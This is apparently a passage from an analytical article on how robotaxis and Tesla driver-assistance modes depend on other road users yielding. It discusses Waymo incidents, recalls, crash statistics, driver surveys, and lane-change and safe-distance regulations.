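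Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular incidents. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely at stop signs. Ludwick said it designs them to respect the rules of the road, but that those rules can conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but a delivery truck parked in the lane forces a choice between the two. That is a fair explanation for crossing the line to pass the truck, but not for an illegal U-turn or a lane change without a signal, because no other rule required either of them.

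The newspaper doesn't give a date for the change, which may not have happened all at once, since Waymo updates its software regularly. One witness saw the tunnel manoeuvre in September 2025, the same month police stopped a Waymo in San Bruno. Without a clear date, nobody outside the company can precisely compare its driving before and after the change.

### The crosswalk test

A year before that article, Waymo's cars were already failing to give way to at least one pedestrian. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, tested them at a marked crosswalk near his home, on a San Francisco street with a 35 mph limit. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*, he describes stepping onto the crosswalk, looking at an approaching Waymo and waiting to see whether it would stop. Often it drove past, even when he was stuck on the median.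 *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) dates the test to December 2024 or shortly before.

Fowler filmed more than a dozen failures to stop in a week, and Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* (2025) reports that about 30% of the cars stopped. If both figures describe the same trials, there were perhaps 20 trials and 6 stops, so the true rate at that crosswalk could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Even 54% is low, given that California law requires drivers to stop there. But this is only one crosswalk, and comparing the cars with human drivers would require knowing how many of those drivers stop there.

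This could be a case of relying on conventional deference, since someone who steps off the kerb, stops and looks at the car appears to be waiting for it to pass. Waymo said its cars weigh various factors before stopping, which is compatible with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. The software might instead have failed to recognise that Fowler wanted to cross. The film would show a car driving past in either case. The difference is in what the car would have been ready to do if he had kept walking, which he couldn't safely test. Each time he stood still, the car also logged another example of a pedestrian giving way, so retraining on those logs could reinforce the habit of driving past.

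At that speed, a car has little room to correct for a wrong prediction. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car doing 35 mph (about 15.6 metres per second), the car has to brake at about 6.1 metres per second squared to stop in time, even if it reacts instantly. A car that had slowed to 20 mph as a precaution would need only about 2.0, and could still go first if the pedestrian waited.

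The test took place in 2024, when Waymo's cars were still among the most polite drivers on the road, according to The Wall Street Journal, and let other cars go first at stop signs. Yet they drove past a man standing on a crosswalk. Copying human custom could produce both behaviours, because custom favours the car over a waiting pedestrian but favours neither driver when two cars reach a stop sign together. A company's description of its fleet as cautious or assertive overall may therefore hide large differences in how the cars treat drivers and pedestrians.

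### Getting out of a school bus's way

A car can also go first because its software is designed to make it drive considerately. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, since children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in a filing to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

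Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from impeding priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move on to clear the road, a problem the feature had not caused before. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars in November.

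Waymo's cars started going first because the company changed a prediction and the cars also followed a rule about courtesy. Nobody had to make them more assertive. The faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, around the time residents noticed bolder driving, but Waymo doesn't connect the two in its filing, and the bus problem has a separate explanation.

In November 2026, the regulator began examining whether the update had failed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

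### Crash rates before and after the change

Overall, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by US insurers. Its researchers, Teoh and colleagues, read the incident descriptions in crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Companies report even trivial contact, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared the rate of these crashes with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas and years.

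Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 4.06 for human drivers. The table also includes two figures, for injury crashes and single-vehicle crashes, from Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
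| Crashes with an injury | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Being rear-ended | 40% lower |

The last two rows differ as expected, because whether a Waymo runs into the car ahead depends mainly on its own software, while whether it is hit from behind depends largely on the other driver. A car that relies on others to brake shifts some of its risk from hitting the car ahead to being hit from behind or from the side.

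Waymo's advantage was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, its rate was slightly higher than the human one, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. The whole study is also based on few crashes. Claims Journal (2026) reports 89 police-reportable crashes involving Waymos, 64 of them in driverless operation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the cars didn't use freeways during the study, and that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are aboard.

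These data cannot show whether the more assertive style is safe, because they cover July 2021 to December 2024 and end about nine months before the first incident The Wall Street Journal described.

In September 2026, Waymo published more recent figures of its own, covering 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June. It reported 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These totals include many miles driven after the change in driving style, but they are cumulative, and Waymo doesn't split them by date or software version.

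A rough split is possible, because an earlier analysis by Waymo found 79% fewer injury crashes over the first 56.7 million miles. If the human benchmark per mile was the same throughout, the reduction over the remaining 213.3 million miles was

$$r=\frac{270\times0.82-56.7\times0.79}{270-56.7}\approx0.83$$

or about 83%. That is slightly better than before, so there is no sign of a large rise in injuries. The assumption behind the formula is shaky, since Waymo was expanding and its mix of cities will have changed. The later miles also begin too early. The IIHS study counted nearly 50 million miles by the end of 2024, so the 56.7 million mark probably fell in early 2025, months before anyone reported bolder driving.

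Assertive driving could cause a modest number of injury crashes without noticeably changing these figures. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo's cars had about 185. Suppose assertive moves caused 20 of those 185. Without them, the reduction would have been 84% rather than 82%.

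Crash figures also leave out cases where the other side braked in time, such as when a Waymo turns across an oncoming driver who has to brake hard to avoid a collision. Fowler's experience is similarly compatible with the low rate of pedestrian injuries, because a car can take the right of way from pedestrians who wait and still stop reliably for the rare one who doesn't.

### Encounters that nobody counts

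Nobody publishes a count of all the encounters in which a robotaxi or a person had to give way, so we can't tell how often robotaxis rely on people to do it. Companies report crashes, police write citations and bystanders film alarming or funny incidents, but none of them has much reason to report an uneventful encounter, such as a Waymo taking its turn at a stop sign.

Without a count of contested encounters, the number of incidents means little. Ten videos of a car pushing in would be a bad record over 1,000 contested encounters but a good one over a million. Even Cruise's count of its unprotected left turns, mentioned earlier, didn't separate out the contested ones.

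Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Waymo's recall reports covered 3,067 vehicles in late 2025 and 4,488 a year later. If each car drove as much and as well as before, the number of incidents would still have risen by 46%. Citations can also increase because the law changes. When The Wall Street Journal published its article, California police couldn't cite a car without a driver, and California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that they now can. Publicity probably has an effect too, because people who have read that Waymos drive like New York cabbies are more likely to notice one that does and to film or report it.

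The companies could fill most of this gap, because their cars record the position and speed of everyone nearby. They could report how often a car went first in a contested encounter and how hard the other road user then had to brake. Until they do, outsiders can use incidents to learn what kinds of mistake the cars make, but not how common each kind is.

### Driving past a police roadblock

In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. In one of the incidents behind the ban, a car tried to get past the police, which looks at first like extreme assertiveness.

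It happened at a traffic break, a kind of moving roadblock. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes. Drivers behind them slow down, which opens a clear stretch of road ahead where crews can remove debris or deal with a crash. There are no signs with instructions, but most drivers understand that they shouldn't overtake.

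A Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to overtake police cars. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that it edged towards an opening near the cars, hesitated, and went back into line after officers closed the gap. Rivers (2026) adds in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. Potter dates this to 6 November, while Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, dates it to 10 November.

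Construction zones were the larger problem. In May, a Waymo drove at speed through one on a freeway, and the company stopped its freeway service for about two months. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the problem to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The cars returned to freeways in late July and early August. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymos entered closed lanes eight more times. The company updated its software on 6 November, but three days later three of its cars drove into lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026).

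On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues Waymo's permit, barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways and called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, reports that the department cited both the traffic break and the construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways in every state and, on 19 November, filed two recalls covering its fleet of 4,488 cars. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, and at the end of the month it was still working on a permanent fix.

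In these cases the cars failed to give way, which is a different fault from counting on others to give way. A car that turns into a 3-second gap does so because its planner predicts that the oncoming driver will brake. The Waymo on Interstate 280 probably wasn't relying on such a prediction, since it had an opening in front of it and no other driver needed to brake to let it through. It seems to have missed that the patrol cars were signaling everyone to stay behind them.

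The two faults need different remedies. Even if Waymo had set its cars to accept only 12-second gaps, this car could still have gone for the opening, because an empty lane is a very large gap. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that before the department lifts the ban, it wants proof that the system can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Better recognition wouldn't make the cars less assertive towards ordinary drivers, because a car that recognised every patrol car and traffic cone could still cut in front of people at junctions.

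The faults can still have similar results. An officer had to swerve to hold the Waymo back, and a road worker might have to jump out of the way of a car in a closed lane, whether or not its software predicted that they would. The faults could also reinforce each other, because a company that teaches its cars to drive round a parked delivery truck makes them readier to go round obstructions in general, including police cars. None of the reports on the ban establishes such a link.

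The second recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a Waymo obeyed an officer until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers's article describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. If an officer tells human drivers to wait and a truck then briefly hides the officer, most will keep waiting because they assume the instruction still stands. The family at the kerb similarly assumed that the car that had stopped for them would stay stopped.

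### Robotaxis that wait for each other

When a car hesitates among human drivers, one of them usually loses patience and goes, which helps the hesitant car. Robotaxis don't get that help when there are no human drivers around. In October 2026, pedestrians filmed a standoff between a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, observes that developers prepared these cars for people's erratic driving, and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. Herger doesn't say what caused the standoff, and the film doesn't show the cause.

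Simple arithmetic shows how much a single human can help. Suppose three cars are waiting at a junction and each starts to move in any given second with probability *p*. If exactly one moves, it goes through and the tie is over. If two or three move, they all stop again. The chance that the tie ends in a given second is

$$P=3p(1-p)^2$$

With *p* = 1%, this chance is about 2.9%, and the standoff lasts 34 seconds on average. If one of the cars is replaced by a human driver with a 30% chance of moving in any second, the chance rises to about 31% and the average wait falls to just over 3 seconds. A company that tested its cars only among human drivers might never find out how much the cars depend on someone else to go first.

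Self-play doesn't necessarily solve this, because Waymo, Tesla and Zoox each run different software, and a habit that breaks ties within one fleet may not work with another. Even cars from a single fleet can obstruct each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, published an account of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis when traffic signals were dark. According to the account, somebody may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. Waymo said that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but occasionally request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go.

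### People who step out to see what happens

Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would step in front of automated cars because they could be sure the cars would stop. Some people have started to test whether the cars do stop. In September 2026, a man hid behind a pole and jumped into the street in front of a Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals that Tesla had just begun to run commercially in Austin, Texas. Carscoops' *PSA* describes a video in which the car stopped, the man ran alongside it and stepped out again, and the car stopped every time.

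He delayed other people, including a Jeep driver who got stuck behind the Cybercab and had to change lanes to get past. He didn't seem to want to get anywhere himself, so he wasn't exploiting the car in the usual sense. Carscoops also quotes an investor who worried about the passengers, because anyone can trap them by standing in front of the car.

The stunt showed almost nothing about how reliably the car stops. A car that failed to stop a quarter of the time would still pass ten such trials in a row about 6% of the time, and the man made only a few. It would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure to be reasonably sure that a car fails less than once in 1,000. People who step out like this are relying on the car's reputation, and a popular video improves that reputation more than it should. Someone who has watched a Cybercab stop may try the same thing with a different company's car,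 or step out too close for any car to stop.

There is no count of how often people do this, and one man jumping out from behind a pole isn't evidence that pedestrians in general have begun to push in front of robotaxis, as Millard-Ball expected they would. Better evidence would be people at ordinary crosswalks gradually coming to wait less for robotaxis than for human drivers. The videos people share are much less likely to show that kind of change.

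### Delivery robots on the pavement

Delivery robots have the same problem on pavements, at walking pace. A robot that stops whenever someone is close can move along a crowded pavement only if people step aside for it. Pelikan's advice to move promptly when people make room applies here too. At this speed a wrong guess rarely injures anyone, so there is less reason for caution than on the road.

The people who don't step aside for a robot are often those who can't. Someone in a wheelchair may have no room to pass on a narrow pavement, and a blind pedestrian may not know the robot is there. If 99 people in 100 step aside and a robot meets 300 people a day, it will block three. If it follows the same route every day, they may well be the same three people. An engineer who looked only at the average would conclude that people almost always give way.

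## What drivers expect and what the rules allow

Robotaxi companies decide how assertive their cars are, and other road users have little say. To find out what drivers would choose, Zhou, Woodman and Su (2026) showed 103 people in the UK simulated videos of an automated car and a human-driven car meeting where there were no traffic lights. The automated car had the right of way in some videos, the human driver had it in others, and in the rest it was unclear. The cars either crossed paths or wove across each other's lanes, and the automated car drove either aggressively or defensively. Each participant judged all 12 combinations.

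Drivers wanted the automated car to go first when it had priority and to yield when the human driver did. When priority was unclear, they generally preferred the defensive style, although they accepted an aggressive car if the two cars were crossing paths at low speed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that automated cars shouldn't always yield. The New York simulator experiment supports this, since the always-yielding car caused the most hesitation.

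A company that wanted to follow these preferences would still have to determine when priority is unclear. The researchers decided who had priority in each video, but drivers on the road have to agree on it. In New York, few participants mentioned the rule that gives priority to the car on the right. A car that asserts its priority under that rule may seem to the other driver to be pushing in. If drivers want a defensive car whenever they are unsure, the car should hold back in some encounters where the law is clear.

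The participants were all drivers, so the survey doesn't show what pedestrians want. The drivers also lost no time and faced no danger when the car on the screen went first.

### What drivers say they would do to an automated car

Other surveys have asked how drivers would treat an automated car. Liu (2022), in *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, describes a 2020 survey of 998 drivers, about half from China and half from South Korea. They rated how likely they were to engage in each of 11 kinds of aggressive driving, on a scale from 1 to 10. Some read that the other car was automated, and the rest read that a person was driving it. Drivers reported a greater intention to "bully" automated cars than human drivers.

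"Bullying" may be too strong a word for some of the behaviour. In one scenario, a slow car is ahead in the middle lane and the participant can overtake it on the right. That is inconsiderate, but the driver may only want to get past. Drivers' attitudes to automated cars explained less than 1% of the variation in their intention to bully them (a correlation of −0.087).

Liu suspected that people see less wrong in bullying an automated car than a human driver. To test this, Liu, Zhai and Li showed 956 people a video of a car braking suddenly in front of another, and told them that the second car was either automated or driven by a person (*Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, 2022). People judged the braking less harshly when the victim was automated, but only if the questions reminded them who the victim was. This fits the laboratory games, in which people felt less guilty about exploiting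 a machine. It also suggests that the effect depends on people keeping in mind that the other car is automated, which drivers in heavy traffic may not do.

In another of the surveys Liu describes, 622 participants reported more anger at annoying driving by an automated car than at identical driving by a person. An assertive automated car that misjudges an encounter could therefore anger people more than a human driver who made the same mistake. But when the researchers asked about ordinary courtesy and patience in nine situations, drivers said they would treat automated and human-driven cars about equally well.

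A newer survey found the opposite of the 2020 result. He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, questioned 194 drivers in Wuhan, a Chinese city with driverless taxis. On average, the drivers were less aggressive towards automated cars than towards human drivers in four of five situations, and equally aggressive in the fifth. Where the road loses a lane, for example, average aggressiveness was 3.46 towards automated cars and 3.65 towards human drivers. The researchers think drivers see automated cars as more dangerous to deal with.

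The measure He and colleagues used is poorly suited to settling the disagreement. Drivers rated how likely they were to act aggressively from 1 to 5, but the average includes only ratings of 3 or more. If 90 drivers in 100 answered 1 and the other 10 answered 5, the score would be 5, higher than if all 100 had answered 4. The statistical test is also weaker than the sample size suggests. The reported test value of 3.37 and probability of 4.3% are consistent with each other only if the test compared a handful of averages rather than 194 people.

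Both surveys may accurately reflect what their participants believed. In 2020, few drivers in either country would have met an automated car, and they may have imagined one that drove timidly. By the Wuhan survey in September 2023, residents could see driverless taxis on their streets, and 80% of respondents said they would feel safer with a human driver handling an emergency. A driver who doubts that the car will react properly has good reason to leave it more room.

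### Why answers differ from conduct

He and colleagues warn that their participants gave rather conservative answers that differ from behaviour in actual traffic. People may not want to admit to bad driving, even in a survey. They also answer without the pressure of running late or facing an oncoming car.

Drivers in a simulator seemed to behave differently from how people in the 2020 survey said they would. TRL, a British transport research company, had 60 people each make ten drives in which they met automated cars, either at a give-way junction or while overtaking a slow vehicle. Most treated the automated cars like any others, according to Road Safety GB's *Majority of human drivers don’t ‘bully’ autonomous vehicles*. Nick Reed of TRL said that people may have found the cars hard to recognise, or may not yet have understood how they behave. A questionnaire removes both obstacles by telling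 people that the car is automated and often implying how it will react.

Surveys could therefore overstate how often people exploit automated cars now, yet predict reasonably well what people will do once they are familiar with the cars. The Dutch field test is some evidence for this, because its drivers knew which car was supposed to be automated and accepted smaller gaps in front of it.

People's preferences also depend on whether they imagine themselves inside the automated car or outside it. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), a research review, describes a study in which what people preferred for society differed from what they preferred for themselves. They trusted selfish driving algorithms more and personally preferred them. The UK drivers who wanted an automated car to hold back were judging it from outside, and might choose differently as its passengers.

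### Owners who choose a driving mode

Tesla lets owners choose how assertively their cars drive themselves. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner watches the road. The owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five modes.

| Mode | What the manual tells the owner |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives under the speed limit |
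| Chill | Uses slower lanes and makes minimal lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry and changes lanes more often still |

The descriptions leave out how small a gap the car will accept and whether it will move in front of a driver who then has to brake. But the number of lane changes matters even if the gaps stay the same. If 1 lane change in 50 makes someone brake hard, a car that changes lanes 5 times a trip does this about once in 10 trips, and one that changes lanes 15 times does it about three times as often. Owners also can't easily choose a higher speed without getting the extra lane changes, because the scroll wheel that used to set a maximum speed now selects a mode, according to Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own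 speed*.

Owners guess at the missing information. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of cars with driver assistance, 12 of whom drove Teslas with an earlier set of modes. One thought the aggressive mode drove more like a human, because people roll through stop signs all the time. Another found Chill so conservative that the car stopped completely at speed bumps, which a following driver might not expect. A third chose Chill for his wife's comfort, but it made him seasick by holding its speed round ramps.

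One owner started with cautious settings and chose more aggressive ones as he came to trust the software. His trust came from his own experience in the car, and he had much less chance to see how hard the drivers behind him were braking. An owner who has never crashed could keep choosing more assertive settings without learning that other people were preventing crashes.

The interviews also show why an owner might feel forced to be assertive. One woman said she kept the following distance at its shortest setting because other drivers would otherwise cut in front of her all the time. Everyone in her area did the same. She kept it there even though she knew that Tesla had blamed a crash on a driver's use of that setting. A driver who shortens the gap loses fewer places in the queue, but if all drivers do it, nobody gains a place and everyone has less time to brake.

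The drawbacks of a driving mode fall mostly on people who didn't choose it. Suppose an assertive mode saves its owner 60 seconds on a trip and delays 40 other drivers by 2 seconds each. The other drivers lose 80 seconds in total, more than the owner gains, but only the owner can choose the mode. Not every owner will use it to get ahead. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, some Tesla drivers said they had stopped speeding or competing with other drivers once the car did the driving, because they no longer cared when they arrived.

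In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, contacted Tesla about its Mad Max mode after drivers reported on social media that it could exceed speed limits. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) quotes the agency's reminder that the person behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". That gives owners a legal reason to supervise the car closely, but it doesn't help them choose a mode, since the manual doesn't specify which gaps the car will take.

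### The setting that rolled through stop signs

One earlier Tesla setting went beyond what the law allows. From October 2020, some Teslas could pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car did this only if the owner had enabled the feature in the profile settings, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had a good view and detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Motor Authority reported that the feature worked only in Assertive mode.

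Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then agreed to recall 53,822 cars. The recall switched the feature off through a software update. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries.

If the detection worked, the rolling stop wasn't assertive, because it relied on the car's cameras and nobody was there to give way. If a parked van had hidden a cyclist from the cameras, the same move would have been assertive, and the software wouldn't have detected the difference. The danger was probably small, since a car travelling at 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second) and braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 0.8 metres. But an owner can't waive a rule that protects other people, and the regulator treated the setting as a safety defect because entering the junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

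A year after turning off that feature, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars over the same system's behaviour, and Fortune (2023) reports that incomplete stops were again among the examples.

### A limit on the braking that a lane change may force

United Nations vehicle regulations, which many countries in Europe and elsewhere apply, set a number for how much an automated lane change may demand from the driver behind. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers systems that change lanes after the driver switches on the indicator. The car must not begin if an approaching vehicle in the other lane would have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. The calculation has that vehicle start to brake 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins, which is when a front tyre touches the lane marking. The distance between the two must also never fall below what the car changing lanes covers in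 one second. The smallest distance at which the car may start is therefore

$$S=(v_r-v_a)\,t_B+\frac{(v_r-v_a)^2}{2a}+v_a\,t_G$$

where *v*_r is the speed of the approaching vehicle and *v*_a that of the car changing lanes, *t*_B is 0.4 seconds, *a* is 3 metres per second squared and *t*_G is one second. The first term is the distance the approaching vehicle gains before it brakes, the second is what it gains while braking, and the third is the distance left at the end.

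That last distance is also a reserve for drivers who react late. If the driver behind brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the vehicles touch only if the braking starts later than

$$t_{\text{latest}}=t_B+\frac{v_a\,t_G}{v_r-v_a}$$

after the lane change begins. The table gives both results for an approaching vehicle at 130 km/h.

| Speed of the car changing lanes | Smallest distance | Latest start of braking |
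|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 3.7 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 2.0 s |
| 60 km/h | 87 m | 1.3 s |

At 100 km/h, the driver behind could glance at a phone for three seconds and still avoid a crash without braking hard. At 60 km/h, the same glance would force them to brake much harder. The rule keeps the planned braking constant but allows much less inattention when the speeds differ most.

The formula also treats any approaching vehicle faster than 130 km/h as if it were doing 130. On a German motorway without a speed limit, a car at 200 km/h could be 43 metres behind when the lane change starts. Its driver would have to brake at about 12 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, which an ordinary car can't do. The driver who switched on the indicator is supposed to be watching and may notice the other car in the mirror, but without that person the 130 km/h cap would be very dangerous.

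The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Its rules for lane changes took effect in January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The car must aim not to make anyone brake, particularly when it is changing lanes only to overtake. Where traffic makes some braking necessary and no more specific traffic rule applies, the limit is again 3 metres per second squared with a one-second distance. The car can assume that the driver behind will begin braking after 0.4 seconds only if it has already been moving sideways for at least a second with that vehicle in full view of its sensors. Otherwise it must allow 1.4 seconds.

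A car trying to stop safely after a failure may force other drivers to brake at up to 3.7 metres per second squared. This exception is reasonable because a broken-down car in a fast lane endangers everyone, but it makes other drivers bear some of the consequences of the failure.

The regulation also requires a car that detects nothing behind it to allow for a vehicle just beyond the range of its sensors, travelling 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. Where the limit is 130 km/h, a car doing 100 km/h may change lanes only if its sensors reach at least 81 metres behind it. If it is stuck behind a truck at 60 km/h, they must reach 156 metres. Poor sensors therefore make the car less assertive, whereas the rolling-stop feature treated a cyclist the cameras missed as absent.

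Human drivers routinely take gaps that this regulation would forbid. An automated car changing lanes must leave at least the distance the car behind covers in one second, if that car is no faster. In the Waymo recordings, the typical cut-in left 7.58 metres ahead of a car doing roughly 45 km/h, which covers 12.4 metres in a second. An automated car that follows the rule may wait a long time in traffic where human drivers regularly merge.

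It also has to tolerate more from others than it may impose on them. The regulation requires the car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in, provided that the vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is longer than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6}+0.35$$

seconds, where *v*_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second. That is the time needed to react in 0.35 seconds and brake at 6 metres per second squared, twice what the car may force on anyone else. With a speed difference of 10 metres per second, a driver can cut in about 12 metres ahead and the car must still avoid a crash. The asymmetry makes sense because software reacts faster than people do. But it also amounts to a published promise to give way.

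The regulation doesn't cover left turns across traffic. In the earlier example, the turn into a 3-second gap forced the oncoming driver to brake at 2.9 metres per second squared, just within the limit for lane changes. The turn would still have failed the distance test, because the cars only just missed each other.

### Right of way is given, not taken

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a formal model of safe driving that covers more situations. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its best-known formula gives the distance a car should keep from the one in front:

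$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

Here *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes the worst case within set limits, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at *b*_max, while the rear car speeds up at *a* until it reacts and then brakes at only *b*_min. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

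Suppose both cars are doing 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), with ρ at 0.5 seconds, *a* at 2 metres per second squared, *b*_min at 4 and *b*_max at 8. The safe distance is then 8.3 + 0.25 + 39.0 − 17.4, or about 30 metres. Regulation 157 requires 26.7 metres at that speed. If the rear car is certain to brake at 8 instead of 4, the safe distance falls to about 11 metres.

The same distance applies when a car cuts in, because the car is then in front and the driver behind has to brake. If a company assumes that this driver will brake at 8 metres per second squared, its cars can take a gap a third as long as if it assumes 4, and it can say that they follow RSS either way. The formula makes the reliance on other people explicit, but someone has to choose the values that go into it.

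RSS also includes the principle that right of way is given, not taken. A car with priority may expect others to yield, but it must brake for one that clearly isn't yielding if braking would prevent a crash. The car therefore can't commit to going ahead no matter what, which is how a player wins the game of chicken. A driver who knows this could take advantage of it by not yielding.

The principle is harder to apply when people give way by convention. A pedestrian who waits at a crosswalk could count as having given the car priority, even if they are waiting only because it hasn't slowed down. If a company counts everyone who waits as having given way freely, its cars can satisfy the principle as worded and still go first at every crosswalk.

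### When a ship must stop relying on the other

The international collision regulations of 1972 require one of two ships on crossing courses to keep clear of the other. Rule 17 covers the ship with priority, including when the other ship fails to give way, and the instructions change as the danger grows.

At first, the ship with priority must keep its course and speed, because the other ship can plan a safe way round only if the first one is predictable. Priority at sea is therefore a duty as well as an advantage. A captain who slowed down out of politeness could cause the collision both ships were trying to avoid, much as the always-yielding car in New York drew drivers into false starts.

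The ship with priority may act to avoid a collision as soon as it's apparent that the other isn't taking appropriate action, and must act once they are so close that the other could no longer prevent one alone. The other ship must still keep clear throughout, and can't carry on just because the first ship is being cautious.

These stages would pass much faster on the road. Suppose a driver approaches a give-way line at 10 metres per second. Stopping takes 16.7 metres if the driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and 6.3 metres with the hardest braking, at 8. If the driver hasn't slowed by 16.7 metres from the line, an automated car on the main road might reasonably begin to doubt that the driver will stop. About a second later, at the same speed, the driver passes the 6.3-metre point and can no longer stop in time. An automated car doing 15 metres per second needs 14 metres to stop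 even with its hardest braking, so waiting until it must act could be too late, and the useful part of Rule 17 for a car is the permission to act early.

### Drones and aircraft that do not broadcast

Crewed aircraft normally have priority over drones in the United States. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a rule that would let some automated drones rely more openly on people giving way. The rule would cover drones flying at low altitude beyond their operators' sight. They would still yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position electronically, but some would have priority over crewed aircraft that don't, with exceptions such as aircraft taking off or landing.

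The argument for this rule is that a drone can receive a radio signal with cheap equipment, while detecting an aircraft that isn't transmitting requires cameras or radar, which add weight and cost. The rule would also encourage pilots to carry transmitters. But the pilot of a glider or an old light aircraft would have to avoid something very hard to see. A pilot flying at 50 metres per second who first spots a drone 300 metres ahead has 6 seconds to recognise it, work out where it is going and turn away.

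The agency took comments until October 2025. The proposal had no legal force by itself, and a final rule could change its order of priority.

The table compares what each of these rules lets the agent assume.

| Rule | What the agent may assume about the other side | When it must stop relying on this |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 79 and 157 | The driver behind will notice the lane change and brake moderately | Before it starts, if the driver would have to brake harder than the limit |
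| RSS | Others will react within a set time and brake at a set minimum rate | When someone clearly isn't giving way |
| Rule 17 | The other ship will keep clear | It may when the other fails to act, and must when the other can no longer prevent a collision alone |
| US drone proposal | The pilot of a silent aircraft will see the drone and avoid it | When it detects the aircraft, if it can |

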